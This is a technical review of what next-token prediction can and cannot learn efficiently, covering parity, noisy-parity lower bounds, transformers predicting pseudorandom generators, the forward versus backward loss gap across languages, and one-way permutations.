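The theorem uses a simpler measure of loss than log loss, and with noise of variance 1 and a network large enough to compute the parity, it applies only when k is above a thousand. The starting point also matters. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time with small batches and initial weights chosen carefully, but without knowing which parity the network will face. Shoshani and Shamir describe this kind of set-up as making the network carry out Gaussian elimination. Parity is therefore hard for gradient descent from an ordinary random start, which is how developers train language models.

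Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to find the parity of a string of bits, using a mix of short and long texts. Short texts give the bits and then the answer. Long texts also give the parity of the first bit, the first two, and so on, so each step needs only the previous result and one new bit. When 75 percent of the texts were long, the network soon answered perfectly. When only 25 percent were long and each text had 50 bits, its answers were still no better than chance after about ten million texts when it always chose the most probable next token.

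The change came when the share of long texts, p, was about one third. In a long text, the first token after the bits repeats the first bit. In a short text, that token is the answer, which the network cannot compute in one step and which equals the first bit half of the time. If the token equals the first bit, the probability that the text is long is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds one half only when p is above one third. When p is 25 percent, this probability is 0.4, so the text is more likely to stop after that token than to continue, and the network gives the first bit as its answer.

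The network had nevertheless learned the steps. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and was right whenever it did, for an overall accuracy of 62.5 percent. They then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers instead of accurate predictions. Accuracy rose to 100 percent after few further examples, because the long answers earned the reward. The new reward made the network use a method it had already learned from next-token prediction, rather than teaching it to compute parity in one step.

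### A lower bound from noisy parities

Gaussian elimination fails if some of the answers are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions in that case, or even distinguish the noisy answers from coin flips. They call the problem *learning parity with noise*.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use a strong form of this assumption to derive a limit on every efficient learning algorithm, not only gradient descent. They study a simple class of models that score each possible next token by a weighted sum of d fixed features of the text. The source that generates the text need not belong to this class. They measure a model's error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all texts x, where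 P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x under the source and the model. The distance is 0 if the two distributions match and 2 if the source and the model never produce the same text.

Suppose the best model in the class has error e. A good learning algorithm would guarantee an error of at most C · e, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow, with C as small as possible. For texts of H tokens, with H at least as large as d, Theorem 5.3 rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees this for every source with

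C = e^((log H)^(1−c))

for any fixed c above zero. This factor grows more slowly than any power of H. With H = 1,000 and c = 1/2 it is about 14, though the theorem concerns growth and gives no exact figure for a particular length. The result holds even if there are only two different tokens, and even if the algorithm may return a model from outside the class.

The theorem leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a factor such as √H, or one that depends on a power of d. It doesn't apply if the algorithm is given the source's true probabilities as well as samples. With unlimited computation, a constant factor is possible, so the data contain enough information and the obstacle is extracting it efficiently. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses on single tokens can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than H, even with infinite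 data.

In this class, gradient descent can efficiently find the lowest log loss, because every downhill path leads to it. But when the source lies outside the class, the model with the lowest log loss can be much further from the source than another model in the class, and no efficient algorithm can reliably get close to the better one. This supports Kulveit's view that the existence of a good predictor is little evidence of what training will produce. The support is limited because the proof uses sources built around a noisy parity, spread so thinly over the text that each token looks almost like a coin flip, and ordinary prose may contain nothing like this.

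### What one hash pair is worth

Even a complete ability to predict hashes would hardly lower the loss on ordinary text. Suppose the training data contain one pair of a hash and its plaintext per billion tokens. Perfect prediction saves 256 bits on the pair, so the average saving is

256 / 10⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ bits per token.

A grammar rule that applies once in a thousand tokens and saves a hundredth of a bit each time lowers the average loss by 10⁻⁵ bits per token, about 40 times as much as the ability to predict hash pairs. If the two abilities need the same weights, training favors the grammar rule. This is a numerical example of Kulveit's cognitive economy. The frequency of hash pairs is only an assumption, but even if they were a hundred times as common, predicting them would lower the loss by less than three such grammar rules would.

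However, rarity is the smaller of the two obstacles. Over ten trillion tokens, inverting hashes would save 2.6 million bits, easily more than a short program for doing it would take up in the weights, if such a program existed. Developers could also train a network on nothing but hash pairs, so that every pair offered a possible saving of 256 bits. The network would learn the base rates, but after that no small change to its weights would save any of those bits.

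### Pseudorandom numbers that transformers can predict

Many generators of random-looking numbers are much weaker than a secure hash, and they give an idea of how far gradient descent can get. A *linear congruential generator* computes each number from the previous one by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on, and goes through all 16 possible values before it repeats.

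Odd and even numbers alternate in the sequence, although it looks irregular. A predictor that uses only this pattern saves 1 of the 4 bits per number. The remainders after division by 4 repeat in the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2, and using this cycle saves a second bit. In general, when m is a power of two and the sequence repeats only after m numbers, the lowest binary digit has a period of 2, the next a period of 4, and so on. A predictor can therefore lower its loss in separate steps, one digit at a time.

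Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers use these steps. They trained a single-layer network on sequences with m = 2,048 and tested it on unseen values of a and c. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and later doublings in a sequence, as each further binary digit completed a cycle that the network could look back on. Larger networks handled moduli up to 2³² if m stayed the same in training and testing. When m was also new, the network first estimated it from the largest number so far, which worked for moduli up to 2¹⁶.

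Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied *permuted congruential generators* in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These run the same rule on a hidden number, then shift, combine and rotate its binary digits and output only some of them.

| Generator | Largest m | Network | Training data | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same m in training and test | 2³² | 2 layers | 1,024 values each of a and c | 100%, given enough earlier numbers |
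| Linear, new m in test | 2¹⁶ | 6 layers | about 4 million sequences of roughly 512 numbers | at least 60%, given enough earlier numbers |
| Permuted | 2²² | 4 layers, 52 million parameters | about 5 billion numbers | over 90% after about 1,000 numbers |

Success on the permuted generators also depends heavily on the starting point. For m = 2²⁰, a network that started from random weights made little progress in 75,000 training steps and reached only 4 percent accuracy at the 640th number, where guessing would give 0.1 percent. When Tao and Barkeshli started from a network already trained on m = 2¹⁸, the same amount of training worked. Both networks could represent a good solution, but only the second started close enough to one to improve steadily. Ordinary text may provide some of this help by accident, since it contains easy and hard versions of many tasks.

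This approach quickly becomes impractical for larger generators, because the number of earlier outputs the network needs grows as ½√m. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, is a permuted generator with m = 2¹²⁸, so the network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs if the trend continued. As with parity, algebra can handle much larger cases than gradient descent has so far. A cryptographic method that Tao and Barkeshli cite recovers the NumPy generator's hidden number from 64 outputs in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time, provided the attacker knows the multiplier a.

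*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on numbers from the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, when the numbers are reduced to between 8 and 16 bits. That generator is not secure either, since anyone who has seen 624 consecutive full outputs can calculate the rest.

Designers built all these generators to pass statistical tests, not to withstand an attacker. A transformer first exploits their short cycles, a kind of pattern that a cryptographic generator must not have because an efficient test could detect it. Success on the weak generators is therefore no evidence that more training or larger networks would work on secure ones, and Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators to future research.

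## Forward and backward prediction of natural text

Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so nobody can say how far a model trained on ordinary text is from the unbounded optimum. Comparing forward and backward prediction gives a partial answer. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the entropy by having a person guess a text letter by letter. He also had the person guess each letter from the ones after it. As Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler recount in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024), Shannon called this reverse task "subjectively much more difficult", but the scores were "only slightly poorer". Shannon also noted that the entropy is the same in both directions, so a perfect guesser would do equally well in both.

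The result is weak evidence because Shannon's experiment had only one subject. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the experiment with many online workers to check his estimate of 1.3 bits per letter. Language models allow a much larger test of the difference between forward and backward prediction.

### One probability, split in two ways

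For three tokens a, b and c, applying the chain rule from either end gives

P(a, b, c) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | a, b) = P(c) · P(b | c) · P(a | b, c)

A perfect predictor's losses therefore add up to the same total in both directions on every single document, not only on average.

Suppose a weather service issues two-word reports. Half of them are "heavy rain", a quarter are "heavy snow" and a quarter are "light snow". The perfect predictor's losses, in bits, are:

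| Report | Forward (first word + second word) | Backward (second word + first word) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy rain | 0.42 + 0.58 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| heavy snow | 0.42 + 1.58 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| light snow | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The direction of prediction changes which words are hard to predict, but not the total difficulty of predicting the text. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* for any fixed order of the tokens, even a scrambled one. Each conditional probability is the probability of all the tokens read so far divided by the probability of all but the latest. When these are multiplied together, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text.

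Now take two trained models, one for each direction, and measure their average losses on the same new documents. Both losses include the same entropy, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the backward loss is G bits higher, then

G = backward excess − forward excess

The forward excess cannot be negative, so the backward model's loss is at least G bits above the entropy. We can know this without knowing the entropy.

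The gap doesn't show how close the better model is to optimal, since its loss could equal the entropy or be far above it. Equal losses don't show that both models are optimal either. A forward and a backward model that use only word frequencies have the same loss, and both predict very poorly. On a single document, a difference in loss shows that at least one model has the wrong probabilities, but not which one, because a bad model can do better on one document by chance.

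A perfect forward model would also determine the backward probabilities, which one could compute by adding up the probabilities of all possible beginnings. Real texts have far too many possible beginnings for this, so researchers train a separate model for each direction.

### Eleven languages in both directions

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in direction, with the same architecture and settings and the same passages in the same order. They took the text from CC-100, a collection of filtered web pages sorted by language, and made a byte-pair tokeniser with 50,257 tokens for each language. They then cut the text into passages, usually of 255 tokens. For the forward model, they put a start marker before each passage. For the backward model, they put the marker at the end and then reversed the order of the tokens, so that the model started from the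 marker and worked towards the beginning of the passage.

With 405 million parameters and about 27 billion training tokens, the forward model for French reached an average loss of 4.02 bits per token and the backward model reached 4.13, which is 2.65 percent higher. For English, the losses were 4.15 and 4.19, a difference of 0.76 percent. The gap opened early in training and then stayed roughly constant.

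The French gap is 0.107 bits per token, or 27 bits over a passage of 255 tokens, so the backward model typically gives a passage of that length a probability more than 100 million times lower than the forward model does.

The gap grew with the size of the network:

| Parameters | French, forward loss (bits) | French, backward | English, forward loss (bits) | English, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
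| 4.9 million | 6.53 | +0.15% | 6.63 | −0.33% |
| 13.7 million | 5.72 | +0.63% | 5.86 | +0.10% |
| 22 million | 5.31 | +1.49% | 5.48 | +0.11% |
| 55.6 million | 4.75 | +1.64% | 4.93 | +0.26% |
| 162 million | 4.30 | +2.07% | 4.44 | +0.49% |
| 405 million | 4.02 | +2.65% | 4.15 | +0.76% |

If both models came close to the entropy, the gap would have to shrink towards zero. It widened over this range because the forward models improved faster. Direction still matters much less than size. If we interpolate between the rows, the largest backward model for French does about as well as a forward model with 280 million parameters, and the largest for English does about as well as one with 370 million.

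Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained GRUs and LSTMs, two types of recurrent network, with 26 to 101 million parameters. The smallest ones predicted English slightly better backward. In all other cases the forward model predicted better, by up to 0.66 percent in French. They conclude that the asymmetry is intrinsic to the text. The evidence supports this for the direction of the gap, but the size of the gap also depends on the network. The largest French LSTM had nearly the same forward loss as the transformer with 55.6 million parameters, yet its gap was less than half as large.

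When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the 405-million-parameter network on passages of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, the gap increased with length in both French and English. With only two tokens, a model just has to learn how often each pair of neighbours occurs, which should be equally easy in both directions. Differences in the amount of training don't explain the trend, because the networks trained on 64-token passages processed about 52 billion tokens, more than those trained on passages of 256 or 512.

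Nine more languages showed a gap in the same direction. In a comparison of models that again had 405 million parameters but somewhat less training, the backward loss was higher than the forward loss by 0.6 percent in English, 0.9 in Turkish, 1.1 in Finnish, 1.5 in German, 1.7 in Vietnamese, 2.2 in Indonesian, and 2.4 in Greek and French. Papadopoulos and colleagues added three languages at reviewers' suggestion and found gaps of 1.5 percent in Tagalog, 1.9 in Arabic, and 2.4 in Hebrew. Tagalog usually puts the verb first, which is rare, so the gap does not seem to depend on one particular word order. Arabic and Hebrew are written from right to left, but computers store their letters in reading order. Nobody has convincingly explained why the gap is four times as large in French as in English.

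At 1.6 billion parameters, the gap rose from 1.46 to 1.59 percent in German, from 0.94 to 1.17 in Turkish, from 1.07 to 1.85 in Finnish and from 1.67 to 2.81 in Vietnamese. Part of this increase comes from dividing the gap by a smaller loss. In German, the gap itself was 0.066 bits per token at both sizes.

The gap between the forward and backward losses is a weak measure of a model's distance from the entropy. The larger German forward model's loss was 0.37 bits per token lower than the smaller one's, so by the same reasoning the smaller one was at least 0.37 bits above the entropy, much more than the gap of 0.066 bits. Comparing directions does give a cleaner test of where the loss comes from. A model may do worse on one language than on another because the first language has more entropy, but the two directions of one text have exactly the same entropy. The backward model's extra loss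 must therefore come from what it failed to learn or could not compute.

### Models with billions of parameters

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained larger pairs of models at Apple on 350 billion tokens of English web text. On a collection of educational pages, the backward loss was 2.17 percent higher than the forward loss with 2 billion parameters and 2.44 percent higher with 8 billion. On a second collection, it was 2.10 percent higher with 2 billion parameters. These are training losses, but the models trained on each text only once, so their losses on new text should be about the same.

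The gap was 0.074 bits per token at both sizes, although the larger model had four times as many parameters. As a percentage, it again seems to grow with size because the forward loss fell by 0.37 bits per token. The gap is more than twice as large as the one Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for English at 405 million parameters, but the two studies used different texts and tokenisers, so the difference may not be due to size.

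Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, found a gap in the same direction in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. Yin and colleagues claim this is because the text before a token is, on average, more informative about it than the text after it, so the true entropy per token is higher when predicting backward.

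Natural text cannot be inherently harder to predict backward than forward. A particular word can be easier to predict from one side, as "heavy" is in "heavy rain", but the chain rule makes the total optimal loss over a document the same in both directions, and so the average per token is the same too. Yin and colleagues themselves note that both directions have the same optimum. The higher backward loss therefore has to come from the models.

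### Results without a gap

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, dispute that backward text is harder to predict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter network with the architecture of Llama 2, an open model, from random weights on English, German, Korean and Arabic. The loss curves for the two directions were almost identical. A network with 1.1 billion parameters gave the same result in English. The differences in loss on individual texts centred on zero, and more than half of the texts were easier to predict backward. Texts from books and scientific papers tended to be easier to predict backward, whereas repetitive pages such as software manuals tended to be easier to predict forward.

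The experiment is weaker evidence than the measurements by Zhang and colleagues for three reasons. Yu and colleagues compare loss curves rather than final losses, and a gap of 1 or 2 percent is hard to see in a curve that starts several times higher than it ends. They set the learning rate after trials that continued training an existing model rather than starting from random weights. It is also unclear whether they trained two models. At one point they describe feeding in forward and reversed text separately, but at another they credit the equal losses to a model that learned from both at once. A single model would share its weights between the two directions, which could hide a difference that separate models would show.

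Perfect forward and backward predictors would have the same loss as each other on every document. For the models of Yu and colleagues, the difference between the two losses varies from text to text, so the models must give wrong probabilities to many texts in at least one direction. This would be true even if the average losses were equal.

Another exception comes from *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which describes models trained on text with every sentence reversed. Reversed Italian was easier to learn than normal Italian. Reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew were also easier than normal English, but that comparison isn't evidence about direction, because different languages can have different entropies.

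### A higher loss with similar test scores

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, tested whether backward models are worse at a demanding task. They trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. For the backward models, they reversed the text character by character and made a new tokeniser for it. They tested the models on BrainBench, a set of 200 neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a copy in which experts have changed the result. A model picks the version with the lower perplexity, which is 2 raised to its average loss per token in bits.

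At all three sizes, from 124 to 774 million parameters, the backward models had higher perplexity than the forward ones, both on held-out papers and on the BrainBench abstracts. They still picked the real abstract slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest models of both kinds beat the average of 171 human experts.

These results are compatible because BrainBench compares two versions of the same abstract. If a backward model's loss is 50 bits higher than a forward model's on both versions, its choice between them does not change. The test measures whether a model can distinguish the original result from the altered one, while the loss also includes the error on every routine word around it.

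In their follow-up, Luo and colleagues reversed tokens instead of characters and trained 27 networks, covering three sizes, three reading orders and three random starting points. The third order shuffled the tokens of every passage in the same way. The backward models again had slightly higher perplexity than the forward models. The average difference between the two directions, measured in standard deviations of the differences between passages, was 0.19 at 124 million parameters, 0.42 at 355 million and 0.67 at 774 million.

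The result for the smallest networks is weak evidence because two forward networks of that size that differed only in their starting weights were 0.31 apart on the same measure. For the largest networks, starting weights made a difference of only 0.14, well below the gap of 0.67. On BrainBench, forward and backward models again did not differ significantly.

The shuffled models did far worse than either the forward or the backward models, by more than two standard deviations at every size. Since the shuffle is fixed and reversible, it leaves the entropy unchanged, so all of this extra loss is also excess loss. Backward text is nearly as learnable as forward text when compared with text in an arbitrary order. Unlike reversal, shuffling puts neighbouring words far apart.

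Results on other benchmarks are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' backward models beat the forward ones on four of eleven multiple-choice tests. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7 percent against the forward model's 25.0 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 49.2 against 71.6 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The scoring also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. The forward model rated each answer by its probability given the question, and the backward model by the probability of the question given the answer. In Yin and colleagues' tests at 7 billion parameters, the backward model solved 1.2 percent of a set of programming problems, against 13.4 percent for the forward model, and answered 39.1 percent of trivia questions, against 57.3 percent. A difference of about 2 percent in average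 loss is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular task.

### Equal entropy does not make text reversible

Text can be equally predictable forward and backward and still look completely different in the two directions. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, measures this difference with the time-reversal divergence, the KL divergence per token between text and the same text reversed. It is zero only if nobody could tell which way the text runs, however much of it they read.

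A pointer on a dial with three positions moves clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1 at each step. In the reversed record, it moves anticlockwise with probability 0.9. The entropy is 0.47 bits per step in both directions, and a model trained on either direction can achieve that loss. But a forward model that reads the reversed record without retraining has a loss of 3.01 bits per step, which is the entropy plus the time-reversal divergence of 2.54 bits.

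Natural text behaves similarly. Yu and colleagues took the published Llama 2, which had learned from forward text, and continued training it on reversed text. The loss started high and fell quickly, but it stayed above the forward loss. This shows that forward and reversed text differ, but testing whether reversed text is also harder to learn requires training models from random weights.

Sahasrabudhe argues that the training objective does not depend on direction, and predicts that matched forward and backward training runs will have indistinguishable learning curves. The measured gaps contradict this prediction. Sahasrabudhe's proof doesn't cover the backward models in these experiments, because it reverses both the text and the rule for which tokens the network can use. The two reversals cancel, so the network still predicts later words from earlier ones. A backward model predicts earlier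 words from later ones, which is a different task with the same lowest possible loss.

Sahasrabudhe also suggests that a direction-blind objective may fail to capture the direction of language. But such an objective can still capture direction. In the dial example, the best forward predictor gives clockwise moves a probability of 0.9, so it has learned the direction completely, even though its loss is no lower than the best backward predictor's.

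### Possible artefacts

Errors in preparing the text can break the equality between the two directions. Even perfect predictors would then show a gap, so the gap would no longer put a lower limit on the excess loss. Luo and colleagues list several such errors in earlier studies, including the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

Standard tokenisers learn their vocabulary from forward text, which might favour forward models. A new tokeniser made for reversed text can split the same document into a different number of tokens, so losses per token are not comparable. For example, a model that averages 4 bits per token over 100 tokens has a total loss of 400 bits, while one that averages 3.7 bits over 110 tokens has a higher total of 407 bits, despite its lower loss per token. This problem affects the perplexities that Luo, Ramscar and Love reported in 2024, so their evidence for a gap between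 forward and backward models is weaker than it looks. Their follow-up avoids it by using one tokeniser for all reading orders and reversing only its output.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also used a tokeniser trained on forward text in their main experiments. They retrained it on reversed text only as a check, in French and Greek, and the gap kept the same direction and nearly the same size. Luo and colleagues object to such retraining in principle, but it tests whether a forward tokeniser creates the gap, which their own design does not. Their other objection to Papadopoulos and colleagues concerns an experiment with artificial data, not the measurements on natural text. Zhang and colleagues used a forward tokeniser throughout and relied on the check by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

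*Document boundaries.* Without a start marker, a model has no context for predicting its first token, so researchers often leave that token out of the loss. A forward model then skips the first token of the text, and a backward model skips the last. Suppose sentences have 20 tokens, and that without context the first token has a loss of 8 bits and the last, almost always a full stop, has a loss of 0.3 bits. Even for perfect predictors, the backward loss would then be 7.7 bits higher per sentence, or about 0.4 bits per token, which is nearly four times the French gap. The error is much smaller for long passages cut at arbitrary points, whose first and last tokens are about equally hard to predict.

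Papadopoulos and colleagues and the follow-up by Luo and colleagues both used a start marker in every passage. According to Luo and colleagues, their own 2024 study did not use one, and neither did an earlier study by Kallini and colleagues. That earlier study introduced the reversed sentences that the Italian result relies on. Yu and colleagues left out the first and last tokens when they compared losses position by position.

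*Overlap between training and test text.* The limit on the excess loss also assumes that the test text is new, because a model that remembers a passage can have a loss below the entropy. Papadopoulos and colleagues cut their text into passages that each overlap the next by half, and they seem to have shuffled the passages before setting some aside for testing. Much of the test text may therefore have been in the training data. This probably matters little, because the networks had few chances to memorise it. Zhang and colleagues also found a gap with models that never saw a text twice.

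Papadopoulos and colleagues trained most of their networks only once, but they repeated the Greek experiment four times and found a gap of 2.46 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.18. That gap is far too large to result from the random starting weights, although the 0.1 percent gaps in small networks trained on English could.

Researchers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and design the networks themselves, largely by what works on forward text. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave both directions identical settings, so they didn't deliberately favor either one, but those settings could still suit forward models better. None of these studies reports a separate search for the best settings for backward models trained from scratch. Yu and colleagues did try a higher learning rate and a second pass through the data while continuing to train an existing forward model, and the final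 loss hardly changed. The gap persists across transformers, recurrent networks and many model sizes, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain all of it. Better settings could still remove part of a 1 or 2 percent difference.

Unlike a mistake with start markers, poor settings would not invalidate the limit on excess loss. A backward model that trains badly because of its learning rate is still at least G bits above the entropy. But the gap would then reflect how people tune networks rather than anything about language.

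## Why reading order can change the difficulty

By the chain rule, a text has the same entropy whether it is predicted forwards or backwards, but a computer with limited time may get much closer to that entropy in one direction than in the other. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues prove that this happens for some sources if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

### A scramble that loses no information

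A permutation of the n-bit strings maps each string to an n-bit string and never maps two to the same one, so its output contains all the information in its input. A one-way permutation is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The remainder of 2ˣ after division by a suitable large prime is thought to be easy to compute from x but hard to reverse. With the small prime 11, as x runs from 1 to 10, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each number from 1 to 10 appears once. Computing the remainder 6 from x = 9 takes a few multiplications, but recovering 9 from 6 takes a search. Nobody has published a practical way to do that search on an ordinary computer for a suitable thousand-digit prime.

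Suppose each document contains a random n-bit string x and its scrambled form y. The entropy is n bits in either order. If x comes first, an efficient predictor loses n bits on x and nothing on y, which it can compute. If y comes first, it also loses n bits on y, because the scrambled form of a random string is itself random. It then has to predict x. Theorem 13 in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* compares the two totals:

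H(X | Y) + H(Y) > H(Y | X) + H(X) + c · log₂ n

Here H is the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time predictors, and the inequality holds for any constant c once n is large enough.

The proof uses a predictor to invert the permutation. A guess at x sampled from the predictor's probabilities is right, on average, as often as the probability the predictor gives to the true x. If the permutation is one-way, this average falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. The average loss is at least the loss at the average probability, because lowering a probability adds more log loss than raising it by the same amount removes. (Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 give an average loss of 2 bits, while their mean, 5/16, gives 1.68.) So the average loss on x is at least c · log₂ n bits. For n = 1,024, a success rate below 1/n⁵ means an average loss of more than 50 bits.

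In the example with eight letters and their hash, most of the excess loss fell on the hash. Here y is truly random and all of the excess loss falls on x, as in Yudkowsky's informal account.

The guaranteed gap is much smaller than the gap in the theorem about seeds and pseudorandom strings, which grows in proportion to n. One-wayness alone cannot guarantee much more. For example, a permutation could copy most of its input and scramble only (log₂ n)² bits, which is 100 bits when n = 1,024. If reversing the scrambled part takes time exponential in its length, the whole permutation is still one-way, but guessing the scrambled bits blindly adds only 100 bits to a predictor's loss.

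*Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier form of the bound, credited there to Vadhan and Zheng, that covers every one-way function, not only permutations. The paper also considers a predictor that has to produce the input in short blocks, as a language model does with tokens. Anyone can check a complete input by running the function on it, but on average over the blocks, no efficient test can distinguish a single block from one with more entropy.

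Theorem 13 also means that the symmetry which Sahasrabudhe finds in the training objective cannot make both orders equally easy for an efficient predictor.

### Predictions that contradict each other

Now suppose one efficient system answers questions in both directions. It gives probabilities P(x) and P(y | x) for reading x first, and P(y) and P(x | y) for reading y first. Bayes' theorem requires

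P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

because both sides are the probability of the same pair. Finzi and colleagues show that a system which predicts well in the easy direction must break this rule. If its loss is at most n + ε bits on x and at most ε bits on y given x, then for some x the left side is more than nᶜ/4^ε times the right side. With n = 1,024, c = 5 and ε = 1, that is a factor of about 280 trillion. The proof in fact bounds the average of the logarithm of this ratio, so the contradiction is not confined to a few odd strings.

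The system cannot correct its answers by applying Bayes' theorem. Under the theorem, P(x | y) should be 1 for the one string x that scrambles to y, but the system would have to reverse the permutation to find x.

This result depends on Finzi and colleagues' requirement that a predictor produce samples as well as scores. A program that only scores finished pairs could easily satisfy Bayes' theorem by running the permutation on x and returning 1 if the result is y and 0 otherwise, but it cannot produce samples efficiently. A next-token predictor always can, since it gives a probability to every possible next token and can draw one at a time. The contradiction therefore applies to language models but not to every fast way of scoring text.

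### Eight steps of Rule 30, forward and in reverse

Finzi and colleagues looked for the same effect in a trained network. They ran Rule 30, the cellular automaton from their experiment with hidden bits, for eight steps on a ring of n cells. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture to predict either the final row from the starting row or the starting row from the final one. Its loss reached the entropy in the forward direction, but in reverse it stayed above the entropy as they increased n. They also wrote a program for one step of such an automaton in RASP-L, a small language for computations that transformers can carry out, as evidence that a transformer can represent the forward solution.

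They describe Rule 30 as believed to be one-way, but eight steps of it are not. The rule sets each new cell to

new = left XOR (centre OR right)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The same formula gives the left cell when the other three are known:

left = new XOR (centre OR right)

To undo one step, a program can guess two neighbouring cells of the earlier row, use the formula to work out the next cell to the left, and continue around the ring until it returns to the two guessed cells. If the calculated values match the guesses, it has found a possible earlier row. There are four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors, and going back eight steps leads to at most 65,536 starting rows, usually far fewer. The running time grows in proportion to n. Rule 30's reputation for being hard to reverse comes from a different task, in which the observer sees just one cell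 of each row.

The experiment therefore shows that a network can do worse with one order than the other even though a fast program exists for both. The network may have had too few serial steps, or training may have missed the solution. Finzi and colleagues report neither the network's size nor the length of training for this run, so it is unclear whether a larger network or longer training would have closed the gap.

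### Chess games with the ending first

Their second experiment used human games from the chess website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves before a line describing the final position, and the other put the final position first. A predictor that sees the moves first can compute the final position just by playing them out, but one that sees the position first has to work out how the players got there.

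Different move orders often lead to the same final position. In a common opening, White advances the king's pawn and then brings out a knight and a bishop. Moving the bishop before the knight would lead to the same position, but most players move the knight first. Knowing such habits lowers the loss when the position comes first, though it also helps when the moves come first.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 160 million parameters and 3 to 24 layers on up to about 5 billion characters. They estimated time-bounded entropy from the final loss. To estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure learned, they trained a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network that was learning from the real games. They then summed the KL divergence between teacher and student over all training steps, which measures how many bits are needed to specify the text the student trains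 on.

With enough computation, the position-first order had higher loss and higher epiplexity. With little computation, the two orders gave the same results, probably because the networks had learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

To test whether the extra structure was useful, they trained 10-million-parameter models from each order on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models were equally accurate on chess puzzles rated above 2,000, which ask for the best moves. The position-first model was clearly better at judging, on a nine-point scale, which side is ahead and by how much.

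The second result gives some support to the idea that hard prediction builds ability, but the task format may explain part of it. Each example gave a position and then asked for a judgement. The position-first model was trained throughout to predict what comes after a position, while in the other model's training nothing came after one. The puzzle results count in favour of the harder order, because the moves-first model did no better even though the puzzles used sequences of moves, which should have favoured it.

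A prediction task can be hard without teaching a network anything. Finzi and colleagues' transformers made no progress on 48 steps of Rule 30, and the epiplexity stayed near zero. In the same test with Rule 15, which produces simple patterns, the networks soon learned the rule completely. With Rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, they kept improving and gained by far the most structure. A task teaches a network something only if partial progress is possible, as it is with chess games but not with hashes.

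More computation can also reduce the structure a model needs to learn. In a later run with Rule 54, some models had to write out intermediate rows instead of predicting the last row directly. They did worse than the direct models with little computation, but above a certain budget they did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule itself and no longer needed a catalogue of shapes and collisions.

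### Sparse rules with dense inverses

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a milder cause of the gap between forward and backward models, since human language was not designed to be hard to reverse. They distinguished predictions that a backward model cannot represent with any weights from those it could represent but has trouble learning. They built artificial languages to show how each might arise.

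Each line of the first language consists of two primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product. A network with 405 million parameters was trained in each direction on 100 million such lines. The table gives the losses in bits.

| Part of the line | Forward optimum | Forward model | Backward optimum | Backward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
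| Larger prime | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Product | 0 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 31.1 |

The backward model learned to divide, since it predicted the smaller prime almost perfectly given the larger one. But it got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Its excess loss was nearly 18 bits per line, compared with 6.6 for the forward model.

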